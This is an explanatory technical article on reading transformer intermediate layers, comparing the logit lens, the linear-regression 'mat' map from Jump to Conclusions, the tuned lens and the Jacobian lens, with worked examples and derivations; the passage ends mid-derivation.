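# Jump to Conclusions: Linear Maps Between Transformer Layers as an Improved Logit Lens

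## What the logit lens does and where it fails

The logit lens is a technique for reading the intermediate layers of a language model. It passes a vector from one of these layers directly to the model's output step, as if the computation had finished, and lists the resulting words. Researchers use it to study how a prediction forms inside the network, and some methods use the same technique to save computation by stopping early. The logit lens needs no training, but it fails badly on some models and in the early layers of many others. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fix that takes little compute. It converts the intermediate vector with a matrix fitted by linear regression before passing it to the output step.

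### From tokens to vectors and back

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up each input token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

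The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for every position it can use, then takes the weighted sum of vectors from those positions. In GPT-2, a position can use only itself and earlier positions, because the task is to predict what comes next. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a larger vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. The hidden state at a given layer is the model's vector for one position after that layer.

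Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, an arrangement that engineers call a residual connection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step out in full. With h_ℓ for the hidden state after layer ℓ, a_ℓ for the attention update and m_ℓ for the feed-forward update, it is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

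The formula leaves out layer normalization, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. Normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. In GPT-2, the attention and feed-forward parts take a normalized copy of the hidden state as input, so normalization does not change the running sum itself.

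The model makes its prediction only from h_L, the state after the last layer. It normalizes this state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is high when the state points in the direction that W_U associates with that token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for embedding and unembedding.

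### Why an intermediate state looks like a draft

Because every layer adds to the sum, the final state is an intermediate state plus whatever the remaining layers contribute:

h_L = h_ℓ + (a_(ℓ+1) + m_(ℓ+1)) + … + (a_L + m_L)

If those later contributions are small, or mostly strengthen directions that are already present, then h_ℓ roughly approximates h_L. One reason to expect small contributions is that a layer that adds to its input can leave it unchanged by adding zero. Another is that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is lower when a network spreads a change over many layers than when it makes the change in one.

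Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested this picture on Pythia 6.9B, an open model. They compared the updates with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which prediction error grows fastest. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was slight: the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, though random vectors in a space of that dimension would almost never reach even 0.001. When they deleted layers one at a time, the model's error barely rose except when they removed the first layer, which ruined its predictions.

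The layers seem to improve a prediction in small steps, but small steps can add up. A hidden state that closely resembles the one before it may barely resemble the final state thirty layers later, and the usefulness of the prediction read from it depends on that total distance.

### The lens and what it showed in GPT-2

The logit lens takes the draft at face value. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the hidden state at layer ℓ:

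logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

This amounts to setting all the later updates to zero. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the technique under this name in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *interpreting GPT*. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, had presented essentially the same idea a few months earlier.

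The post applied the lens to GPT-2 processing part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses that had the right grammatical type or register, followed by better guesses. Intermediate layers predicted "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an". After "an aut", they predicted "oreceptor", and later layers predicted the correct completion, "oregressive". By the middle of the network, the model's final top prediction was usually already near the top of the ranking.

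Some of nostalgebraist's observations fit the idea of gradual refinement less well. The readouts almost never showed the input token, even just after the first layer, where one might expect the state to still resemble that token. Readers objected that this claim relied on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions, which is asymmetric and cannot serve as a distance along a path. When nostalgebraist repeated the comparison with the input as the reference point, the jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000. In another test, the text repeated a phrase that ended in "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the word the second time, so the information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the network all along, but the lens ranked it first only in the last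 few layers.

These heatmaps cover only a few passages, so they show that the logit lens can work on GPT-2 but not how often it does. Even a good readout has limits. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts such tools for non-experts, points out that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### One set of coordinates for every layer

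The unembedding matrix associates each token with a direction in the space of h_L, because it is trained on final states and not on intermediate ones such as h_10. The lens therefore assumes that a concept at an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states explicitly. Yom Din and colleagues argue that this oversimplifies the model's computation by treating all layers as if they operated in the same space.

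*interpreting GPT* gives a thought experiment in which the assumption fails completely. In it, a network performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily and the network accounts for the rotation in everything it does afterwards. This network would lose no information and produce the same output, but the logit lens would return gibberish at its middle layers. Residual connections make such rotations unlikely, since leaving a vector in place is the easiest thing for a layer to do. Rotations are still possible, though, and a network that must also use the same 1,600 dimensions for other work may move information around.

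### Where the readouts break down

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens revealed little of use in GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar in design to GPT-3, and tried a variant that keeps the last transformer layer and skips only the ones before it. This helped somewhat, but Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions from the variant before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

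They also found the lens unreliable on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of both models, the top token was often the input token. This is not very surprising, since the input embedding is one of the terms in the running sum. But a repeated input token is unlikely to be the model's interim prediction of the next token, so the lens measures different things at different depths and in different models, with no sign to the user that this has changed.

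The clearest examples come from BERT. Yom Din and colleagues masked the last word of "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" and decoded the hidden states directly. At layer 4, the leading candidates included "fellowship" and "agreement". At layer 12, halfway through the model, they were "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors". The final layer's answers were months, with "september" first. BERT normalizes the sum itself after each addition, so its hidden states are not a plain running total like GPT-2's. That may make it an unfair case, but the layer-12 candidates still gave no hint of a date.

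The bias that Belrose and colleagues measured is harder to explain away than a list of odd words, since readers can disagree about which words are odd. They averaged the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's real output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence is the number of extra bits per token needed to encode text from one distribution with a code designed for the other. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was around 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models that differ 75-fold in size, are 0.0068 bits apart.

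Because averaging removes the context of each sentence, ignorance of that context cannot explain the 4-bit gap. A forecaster who knew nothing about a particular sentence could still predict "the" about as often as it occurs, and so show no bias. Belrose and colleagues add that anyone who knew which tokens the lens neglects could bet on them and expect to profit, so the successive readouts cannot be rational updates of a belief on evidence. Part of the cause may be that the later layers add a vector whose average is far from zero. The unembedding would then come to depend on that average, which the lens leaves out.

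Hidden states at different layers differ by more than a constant shift. Belrose and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of entries varies together across many tokens, and so describes the shape of the cloud that the states form. From layer 4 onwards, two entries had such large variance that they dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the similarity between layers fell smoothly as the number of layers between them grew, and in the models they examined the final layer often differed sharply from those just before it. They call this representational drift. Coordinates that change with depth would produce it, but so, to some degree, would layers that simply keep adding new information, because that also changes the shape of the cloud. The drift is a reason to doubt direct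 decoding, but it doesn't show what the decoding missed.

People still use the logit lens despite these problems. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found the shared-coordinates assumption reasonable in late layers and increasingly poor in earlier ones, but they still found the lens "quite useful in practice" on Claude models. The severity of the problem depends on the model and the layer, and users can't reliably judge it from the readouts alone.

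### Two ways for a layer to be unreadable

If the logit lens returns nonsense at layer 5, the model may not have formed a prediction yet, because few attention steps have run and the position has gathered little information from the rest of the sentence. Alternatively, the state may already contain much or all of the prediction, but along directions that the unembedding does not decode. The nonsense would then be an artefact of the lens rather than evidence of how little the model has worked out by that layer.

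In real models, the logit lens seems both to misread early layers and to read them before the model has settled on a prediction. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) decoded four open models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, with the logit lens and with the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer. In early layers, the logit lens mostly produced tokens outside the thousand most frequent in English Wikipedia and gave common words far too little probability. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. The rare words were therefore largely an artefact of the logit lens. But about 80% of the tuned lens's common-word guesses changed by the final layer, so they were closer to guesses based on word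 frequency than to finished predictions.

The correction itself could be producing the common words, since a trained readout falls back on the overall word frequencies of its training text when a state contains nothing it can use. Gupta and colleagues tested a version of this possibility by retraining the correction for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of the word "the" to the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained one of the most common top guesses in early layers, which is evidence against a mere quirk of the training objective. The test does not settle how much the first layer has computed about the particular sentence, but the high rate of later revision suggests very little.

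The rotated network in the thought experiment suggests a more direct test. A single matrix could undo the rotation at any layer, after which the ordinary unembedding would work again. Such a matrix acts on one hidden state at a time and cannot use information from the rest of the sentence. If a matrix fitted on one set of sentences recovers the model's final prediction on new ones, the information must already have been in the intermediate state. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the information could be missing or stored in a form that no matrix can extract. Even success would not show that the model uses what the matrix finds, and Barez and colleagues give the same caution about the logit lens. It remains to be tested how much of the nonsense in the early layers of GPT-2 and BERT a simple fitted map removes.

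## Fitting a matrix between layers and decoding the result

Yom Din and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Google Research released *Jump to Conclusions* as a preprint in March 2023. It appeared in the proceedings of LREC-COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in May 2024. Their linear map, mat, estimates the hidden state at a later layer from the state at an earlier one. They compare it with a baseline, id, which uses the earlier state unchanged as the estimate. When the later layer is the last one, decoding the id estimate gives the logit lens.

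### The regression

Call the earlier layer ℓ and the later one m. Yom Din and colleagues ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through the model, picked one random position in each, and recorded the hidden state there at every layer. Each sentence therefore supplies one pair of vectors, h_ℓ and h_m. They then looked for the matrix A that minimizes

Σ ‖A·h_ℓ − h_m‖²

The sum runs over the 9,000 sentences, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The estimate for a new state h is

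mat(h) = A·h

Regression usually adds an offset, a constant vector, to the product, but mat has none. The same matrix serves every position in a sentence. The procedure needs no human labels, because the model's own later states are the targets, and no gradient descent, because least squares has an exact solution:

A = (Σ h_m h_ℓᵀ)(Σ h_ℓ h_ℓᵀ)⁻¹

*Jump to Conclusions* fits a separate matrix for every pair of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, plus the input embeddings as layer 0, which makes 1,176 matrices. Decoding uses only the 48 matrices that map to the last layer.

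Each row of A is a separate regression that predicts one entry of h_m from all the entries of h_ℓ. In GPT-2 XL, a row has 1,600 coefficients and 9,000 training examples, or 5.6 examples per coefficient. With fewer than 1,600 examples, the regression could reproduce the training states exactly and still be useless on new text. With 9,000, it can't reproduce them exactly, but it still fits some noise. Under idealized assumptions (Gaussian inputs and independent errors), the textbook formula gives an error on new sentences about 22% higher than that of the best possible linear map. The published scores may therefore slightly understate what a matrix can do. Yom Din and colleagues tested every map on 3,000 other Wikipedia sentences so that memorized sentences would not inflate the results.

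The only change for BERT is that "Jump to Conclusions" masks the chosen position in each sentence before running the model, because BERT predicts a word only where a mask token has replaced the original. The BERT matrices therefore apply only to masked positions.

### A two-word example

Imagine a model whose hidden states have two entries and whose vocabulary has two words. The score for "cat" is the first entry of the final state, the score for "dog" is the second, and there is no normalization. At some intermediate layer the state is h = (3, 1), and the regression has produced

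A = [[0, 1], [2, 0]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The logit lens decodes h as it stands. "Cat" scores 3 and "dog" scores 1, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 88%. Multiplying by A first gives

A·h = (0·3 + 1·1, 2·3 + 0·1) = (1, 6)

and "dog" now has a probability of 99%.

Suppose the remaining layers turn h into (1.2, 5.5), so the full model gives "dog" 98.7% and "cat" 1.3%. The top word decoded from the mat estimate is also "dog", although neither entry of the estimate is exactly right. The logit lens's top word is "cat". Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the full model gives to the top word decoded from the estimate, so it is about 0.013 for mat and 4.31 for the logit lens.

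### How well the estimates fit

Yom Din and colleagues first compared the vectors themselves, before any decoding. For each entry of the hidden state they computed

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

and averaged the results over all entries. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate that always equals the mean scores 0.

The score is negative when an estimate does worse than the mean, which can easily happen with id because it has no fitted parameters. Suppose an entry's values in three sentences are 4, 5 and 6 at the earlier layer and 9, 10 and 11 at the later one. The two sets of values are perfectly correlated, but id is off by 5 each time. Its squared errors add up to 75, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 2, and r² is −36.5. Adding 5 to every value would raise the score to 1, while the best single multiplier,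 about 1.97, would raise it only to 0.03. mat has no offset term either, but a full matrix can make up for this if some other entry of the state has nearly the same value in every sentence, because a multiple of that entry works as an offset.

In both GPT-2 XL and the 24-layer BERT, mat had higher r² scores than id across the network. In BERT, id failed completely between most pairs of layers. The paper shows these scores as heat maps without giving numbers. Seshadri (2024), in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, repeated the procedure on GPT-2 XL and two newer models and found that both methods scored lower on longer jumps.

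Yom Din and colleagues infer that a transformer's computation is more linear than residual connections alone would explain, and they say they cannot explain the extra linearity. The inference seems reasonable, but the comparison with id probably exaggerates the effect. As the example shows, a constant shift between layers can greatly worsen id's score, and correcting that shift with a map reveals little about how the layers transform one sentence differently from another.

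A good fit also doesn't guarantee a good readout. The r² average gives every entry equal weight, but the unembedding depends much more on some directions than on others. A small error can therefore change the top word, unless it is in a direction that the unembedding ignores.

### Decoding the estimates in GPT-2

Yom Din and colleagues decoded each estimate of the last layer the way the logit lens decodes a raw state. They scored the result by surprisal and by Precision@k, which is how often the top token decoded from the estimate is among the full model's top k tokens, for k = 1, 5 and 10.

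A Precision@10 of 80% means that the estimate's top token is among the model's ten best candidates 80% of the time. This is often a much easier test than whether the estimate's ten best candidates include the model's top token. Surprisal is the negative log of the probability that the full model gives to the estimate's top token. Seshadri uses the same name for the negative log of the probability that the estimate gives to the full model's top token, so the two papers' surprisal figures are not comparable.

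In the early layers of GPT-2 XL, mat had a Precision@1 of 28% to 45%, a Precision@5 of 52% to 74% and a Precision@10 of 62% to 82%. It beat id, the logit lens, at every layer on both measures. Its lead in Precision@1 stayed above 20 percentage points until layer 44, near the end of the network. Even in the second half of the network, where the logit lens produces readable words, its top token differed from the model's final prediction much more often than mat's did.

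### BERT and the check by hand

The difference was larger in BERT. In the first ten layers of the 24-layer version, id scored close to zero for all three values of k, while mat scored roughly 20% to 60%. In most of the network's layers, mat's Precision@1 was more than 17 points higher than id's.

The example in Section 1, "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a mask, illustrates such a gain. At layer 12, the logit lens ranked "cyclist" first, while mat gave "2009", "2008", "2010", "2006" and "2007". The final layer's candidates were months, so the mat readout fails by Precision@1, but it shows that the state already pointed to a date. At layer 4, the mat candidates were "time", "it", "her", "them" and "work", which don't suggest a date.

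Automatic scores don't capture near misses like this one, so Yom Din and colleagues also judged readouts by hand. They took 50 random news sentences and decoded the 24-layer BERT's state at the mask at every layer from 0 to 24, which gave 1,250 cases. For each, they judged which of the top five tokens fitted the sentence grammatically. The plausibility rate was 85.4% for mat and 52.8% for id, and id had more plausible tokens than mat in fewer than 4.3% of cases. Both rates include 50 cases from the last layer, where the two methods are identical by definition.

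These percentages measure how sensible the readouts look to a person, not how faithful they are to the model. In another of the paper's examples, BERT had to fill the gap in "on your next view you will be asked to … continue reading". At layer 4, mat gave "be", "get", "go", "help" and "have". All five are verbs that can follow "to", but none is among the final layer's top five, which "please" leads. A readout that always gave common words of the right type would do well in the manual check but could still be wrong about nearly all of the model's predictions.

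### Other sizes and other text

Yom Din and colleagues repeated the measurements on GPT-2 models with 12, 24 and 36 layers and on the 12-layer BERT, and found that mat kept its advantage. The smaller models have narrower hidden states, down to 768 entries, so the same 9,000 sentences give up to 11.7 examples per coefficient. The result therefore doesn't depend on a particular ratio of data to width.

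"Jump to Conclusions" also repeats the experiment with English news sentences from 2020 instead of Wikipedia, using 9,000 for fitting and 1,000 for testing, and reports similar results. This makes it unlikely that mat works only because of something peculiar to encyclopedia prose. However, refitting on news is an easier test than applying a matrix fitted on Wikipedia to news, and it doesn't show how well a ready-made map would work on unfamiliar text. All the text was in English, and the inputs were single sentences, so many of the predictions were based on only a few preceding words.

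### Do early layers already contain the final prediction?

The paper's abstract states that GPT-2 and BERT "often predict the final output already in early layers". For GPT-2 XL, "often" means 28% to 45% of the time, so the early readout usually differs from the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues found a similar result with the tuned lens, where roughly 60% to 80% of early top candidates were later revised across their four models. They call those candidates guesses, so the two papers differ more in how they describe early predictions than in the numbers they report.

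Common words could account for part of the agreement. If a state contains little information about the final one, the estimate with the lowest squared error is close to the average final state, which will probably decode to a common word. This counts as correct whenever the full model predicts the same word. Precision@10 is even easier to satisfy, since "the" or a comma can be among the ten most likely tokens in many sentences without being the most likely. The tuned lens's early readouts contain many common words, but they are evidence about mat only by analogy because the tuned lens has a different training objective. Both methods still tend towards the average.

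Two simple baselines would measure the effect. One always guesses the token that the full model predicts most often. The other adds the average difference between the two layers to every state, without a matrix. Yom Din and colleagues report neither. Their only baseline for mat is id, which is very weak in early layers. Where id scores near zero in BERT, always guessing "the" would probably beat it, so mat's lead over id doesn't measure how much information the matrix recovered.

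A constant guess is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. In the tokenized Wikipedia text that Gupta and colleagues counted, "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of tokens. A model's top predictions favor common words more than the text does, but probably not enough for a single word to match 28% of them. In the two BERT examples, mat's predictions at layer 4 also depend on context, with verbs after "to" and mostly pronouns and nouns after "in".

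For GPT-2, a more serious alternative explanation is that the matrix predicts the next word from the last word alone. At layer 0, the hidden state consists of the current token's vector and a position vector. A matrix applied to that state can learn that "York" tends to follow "New", and its prediction will match the full model's whenever the model also settles on the obvious continuation. In such a case the prediction comes from the matrix, using statistics from the 9,000 training sentences, because no layer of the model has run yet. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, at layers 1, 2 and 3.

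In BERT this cannot happen at layer 0, because a masked position starts with the same mask vector in every sentence and only its position vector differs. The score for mat at that layer is therefore close to what a constant guess would score. The paper gives no separate number for layer 0, but it reports that agreement exceeded 25% from layer 3 onwards, after attention had brought in information from the surrounding words. The difference between mat's scores at layers 0 and 3 would be a better measure of what the early layers contribute than the difference between mat and id.

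*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a study of how models use their layers on a reasoning task, raises a related objection to trained lenses in general. It uses the logit lens to measure how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, "rather than what it would become after further processing". A fitted map estimates what the state would become, so even where mat recovers the final token at layer 5, the model may still need its later layers to compute that token.

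The claim holds best for easy words. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that when the final prediction was a determiner, such as "the", it first reached the top of the tuned-lens ranking around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. An average over random positions includes both kinds of words, so a Precision@1 of 35% could come largely from words that need little context.

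### Newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and BERT from 2018, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Seshadri extended the method to Phi-3-Mini and Llama 2 7B, and *One Jump Is All You Need* (2025) used the same two models and GPT-2 XL. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B with a different training objective. They compared layers in detail on the smallest GPT-2, where the earliest layers remained the hardest to decode even with a full matrix.

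The closest test of mat on larger models gave a less encouraging result. In *Patchscopes*, which shares the author Mor Geva with *Jump to Conclusions*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) examined LLaMA 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. They called one of their methods "Tuned Lens", but they fitted it by least squares between hidden states, so it is mat with an offset. They fitted it on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, tested it on 2,000, and measured Precision@1 and surprisal as Yom Din and colleagues had. In the first ten layers, every method did poorly, and the fitted map was only slightly better than the logit lens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had expected low scores there because those layers are still gathering context.

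From layer 10 upwards, another method beat the fitted map in all four models. It inserts the hidden state into a separate prompt of repeated tokens, where the model's remaining layers process it without the original sentence. This suggests that the middle layers held information about the prediction that the fitted map did not recover. The comparison is uneven, because this method runs many nonlinear layers while the map performs one matrix multiplication.

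The map may also have had too little data. Hidden states in LLaMA 2 13B have 5,120 entries, so 10,000 samples provide only about two examples per coefficient, compared with 5.6 in GPT-2 XL. By the same textbook formula, the fitted map's error is roughly double that of the best possible linear map, whereas in GPT-2 XL it was about a fifth higher. The weak early-layer result could therefore mean that larger models form their predictions later, or that the matrices were poorly fitted. Refitting them on several times as much text would help distinguish between these explanations.

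## How the method relates to the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Two other methods also multiply an intermediate hidden state by a matrix before decoding it. The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, appeared in the same week of March 2023 as mat. It trains a matrix and an offset for each layer so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Its matrix is an average of derivatives, which measure how much the final states would change if the intermediate state changed slightly.

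| | mat | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | A·h, no offset | A·h + b | J·h, no offset |
| Target | Hidden state at the same position, in any later layer | Final next-token distribution at the same position | Final hidden states at the same and later positions |
| Objective | Least squares, solved exactly | KL divergence, reduced by gradient descent | None; the matrix is an average derivative |
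| Data | 9,000 sentences, one state from each | 250 steps of 2^18 tokens, about 65.5 million in all | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens |
| Output | A hidden state, to decode or to pass to later layers | A next-token distribution | A ranking of tokens the state disposes the model to produce, now or later |

Belrose and colleagues called mat "relatively similar" to their method and left a comparison to future work. Yom Din and colleagues wrote that it would be valuable to compare the accuracy of the two, and noted that regression needs much less compute. The difference is modest in absolute terms, since a full set of tuned lenses takes under an hour to train on eight GPUs. No test of both methods on the same model and text seems to have appeared since. The lens that Ghandeharioun and colleagues called "Tuned Lens" was a least-squares fit, so their work isn't such a test. *Task Vectors, Learned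 Not Extracted* (2025) fitted a linear map from intermediate to final states in models steered towards a task by an added vector. The map decoded more accurately than the unembedding alone, but this compares it with the logit lens rather than the tuned lens.

### What the objective changes

The tuned lens minimizes the KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the decoded distribution q:

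D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The mat method fits its matrix A by least squares on the entries of the hidden state, but minimizing the squared error in the unnormalized logits, W_U·A·h against W_U·h_L, would give the same A. Each row of A is a separate regression, so the best matrix stays the same whatever fixed weights are applied to the errors. Counting errors in directions that the unembedding ignores therefore doesn't make the fit worse in the other directions. The weights would matter only if the rank of A were restricted, because fitting some directions better could then mean fitting others worse.

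KL divergence changes the fit because its weights vary from one state to the next. The final normalization divides each state by its own standard deviation, so the same error matters less in a large state. Softmax then brings in the probabilities. If e_v is a small error in the logit of token v, and ē is the average of these errors weighted by p, then

D(p‖q) ≈ ½ · Σ p(v) · (e_v − ē)²

An error on a token with a probability of 0.001 hardly counts, and adding the same amount to every logit costs nothing.

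The two objectives also average differently when the intermediate state doesn't determine the final state. Suppose a model without normalization has a final state with three entries, the scores for "cat", "dog" and "the". The same intermediate state occurs in two equally common kinds of sentence, with final scores of (6, 0, 4) in one and (0, 6, 4) in the other. Squared error is lowest at the average final state, (3, 3, 4), which decodes to "the" with a probability of 58%. KL divergence is lowest at the average distribution, which gives "cat" and "dog" 44% each and "the" only 12%. The full model never ranks "the" first in these sentences, so the least-squares readout is always wrong by Precision@1, while the KL readout is right half the time. Averaging final states in this way may explain some of the common words in mat's early readouts.

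### How well the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a lens gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It was also much less biased in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lower bias is less surprising than the other results because an offset trained on KL divergence can correct average token frequencies directly.

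The learned maps transfer fairly well. A tuned lens trained at one layer usually works at nearby layers with a modest loss. The loss is greater where the covariances of the hidden states are less similar (the rank correlation between loss and similarity is −0.78). A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra KL divergence. Yom Din and colleagues tested transfer between two kinds of English text by fitting mat on Wikipedia and applying it to news, and the reverse. In the 24-layer GPT-2, Precision@1 fell by 8% and 5.5% of its original value, while in BERT it changed by about 1% or less.

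Belrose and colleagues also intervened on hidden states to test whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They first looked for the direction whose erasure changes the lens's output most, as measured by KL divergence. They erased a direction by replacing the state's component along it with that component's average value. They then looked for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they erased each direction inside the model and ran the remaining layers.

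At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction was found that had a large influence on the lens and little on the model. A second test, on Pythia 160M, swapped the ten most influential components for those from another text and measured whether the outputs of the lens and the model shifted the same way. The shifts agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and better in late layers than in early ones.

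Nobody seems to have run such tests on mat. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which Yom Din and colleagues alternated between real layers and fitted matrices in the 24-layer GPT-2. Some of these schemes predicted the final token better than a single jump to the final layer. Later layers can evidently process states that a matrix has estimated, but the experiment doesn't identify which features the matrix uses.

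### An average of derivatives

To see what the Jacobian lens computes, add a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions as well. To a first approximation, the final state at position t' moves by

(∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) · δ

The matrix in parentheses is called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes with entry j of the intermediate one. Every sentence and every pair of positions has its own Jacobian, and the lens averages them:

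J_ℓ = E[∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

The average covers prompts, positions t, and all positions t' from t onwards. Gurnee and colleagues decode J_ℓ·h with the usual normalization and unembedding. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix would give the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians across prompts because a single Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how it uses that word in one sentence. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens uses derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states, since including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. With only ten prompts, it found intermediate concepts better than the other two lenses did, and more data improved it modestly.

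### When the average derivative equals the regression slope

Although no regression appears in this recipe, the result can coincide with one. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, set out the argument. Let the target be y = f(h), where h has probability density p, mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A least-squares fit with an offset has the slope

W = Cov(y, h) · Σ⁻¹

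Now take the average derivative of one output entry with respect to one input entry. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to the density:

E[∂f_i/∂h_j] = −∫ f_i · (∂p/∂h_j) dh = −E[f_i · ∂(log p)/∂h_j]

This requires f·p to vanish far from the center of the distribution. When h is Gaussian, the gradient of log p is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting it for all entries at once gives

E[∂f/∂h] = E[f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ] · Σ⁻¹ = Cov(y, h) · Σ⁻¹ = W

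The result is a form of Stein's lemma and doesn't require f to be linear. For example, if f(x) = x³ and x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is E[3x²] = 3. The regression slope is E[x⁴], which is also 3.

Mat's matrix equals W, the slope of a regression with an offset, if the intermediate states have a mean of zero. Otherwise, fitting also adjusts the matrix to compensate for the missing offset. The Jacobian lens has no offset either, but its matrix is an average of derivatives, which does not compensate for one. Its readout can therefore differ from that of the regression with an offset by a constant vector, even if its matrix equals W.

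### Three reasons the equality fails in a transformer

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues respond directly to Yan and colleagues. They object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such heavy tails can make the two quantities differ widely. If x in the cubic example follows a Laplace distribution with variance 1, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the average derivative is still 3 but the regression slope is 6, because rare large values dominate the regression.

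Yan and colleagues anticipated this problem. They show that the gap between W and the average Jacobian is the covariance between the output and the non-Gaussian part of the gradient of log p. On Qwen3-8B, they report that this gap and the error from nonlinearity both shrink as the intermediate layer approaches the last one. Their estimate of the total error adds the two terms but omits a weighting that the algebra requires, of the gap by the covariance of the hidden states, so its agreement with measurement is weak support. The objection rules out any claim that W and the average Jacobian are exactly equal in early and middle layers, but it doesn't settle how useful the approximation is near the output.

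The Jacobian lens also targets something different from mat, because it averages over later positions. Even with Gaussian states, the corresponding regression would predict a mixture of final states from the current and later positions. Yan and colleagues found that the strongest derivatives link a position to itself or its neighbors, or involve a few influential positions. A version of the lens that used only same-position derivatives kept most of its ability to find intermediate concepts. Using only the strongest 20% of position pairs raised the average number of layer and position combinations with an intermediate concept among the top ten tokens from 18.7 with the original lens to 22.1. The choice of positions therefore matters, but future positions don't seem to supply most of the signal.

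The last gap would remain even if every state were Gaussian and every target were the present position. A final state depends on h and also on the states at other positions, which attention reads. Write c for all those other states. The regression slope then becomes

W = E[∂f/∂h] + E[∂f/∂c] · Cov(c, h) · Σ⁻¹

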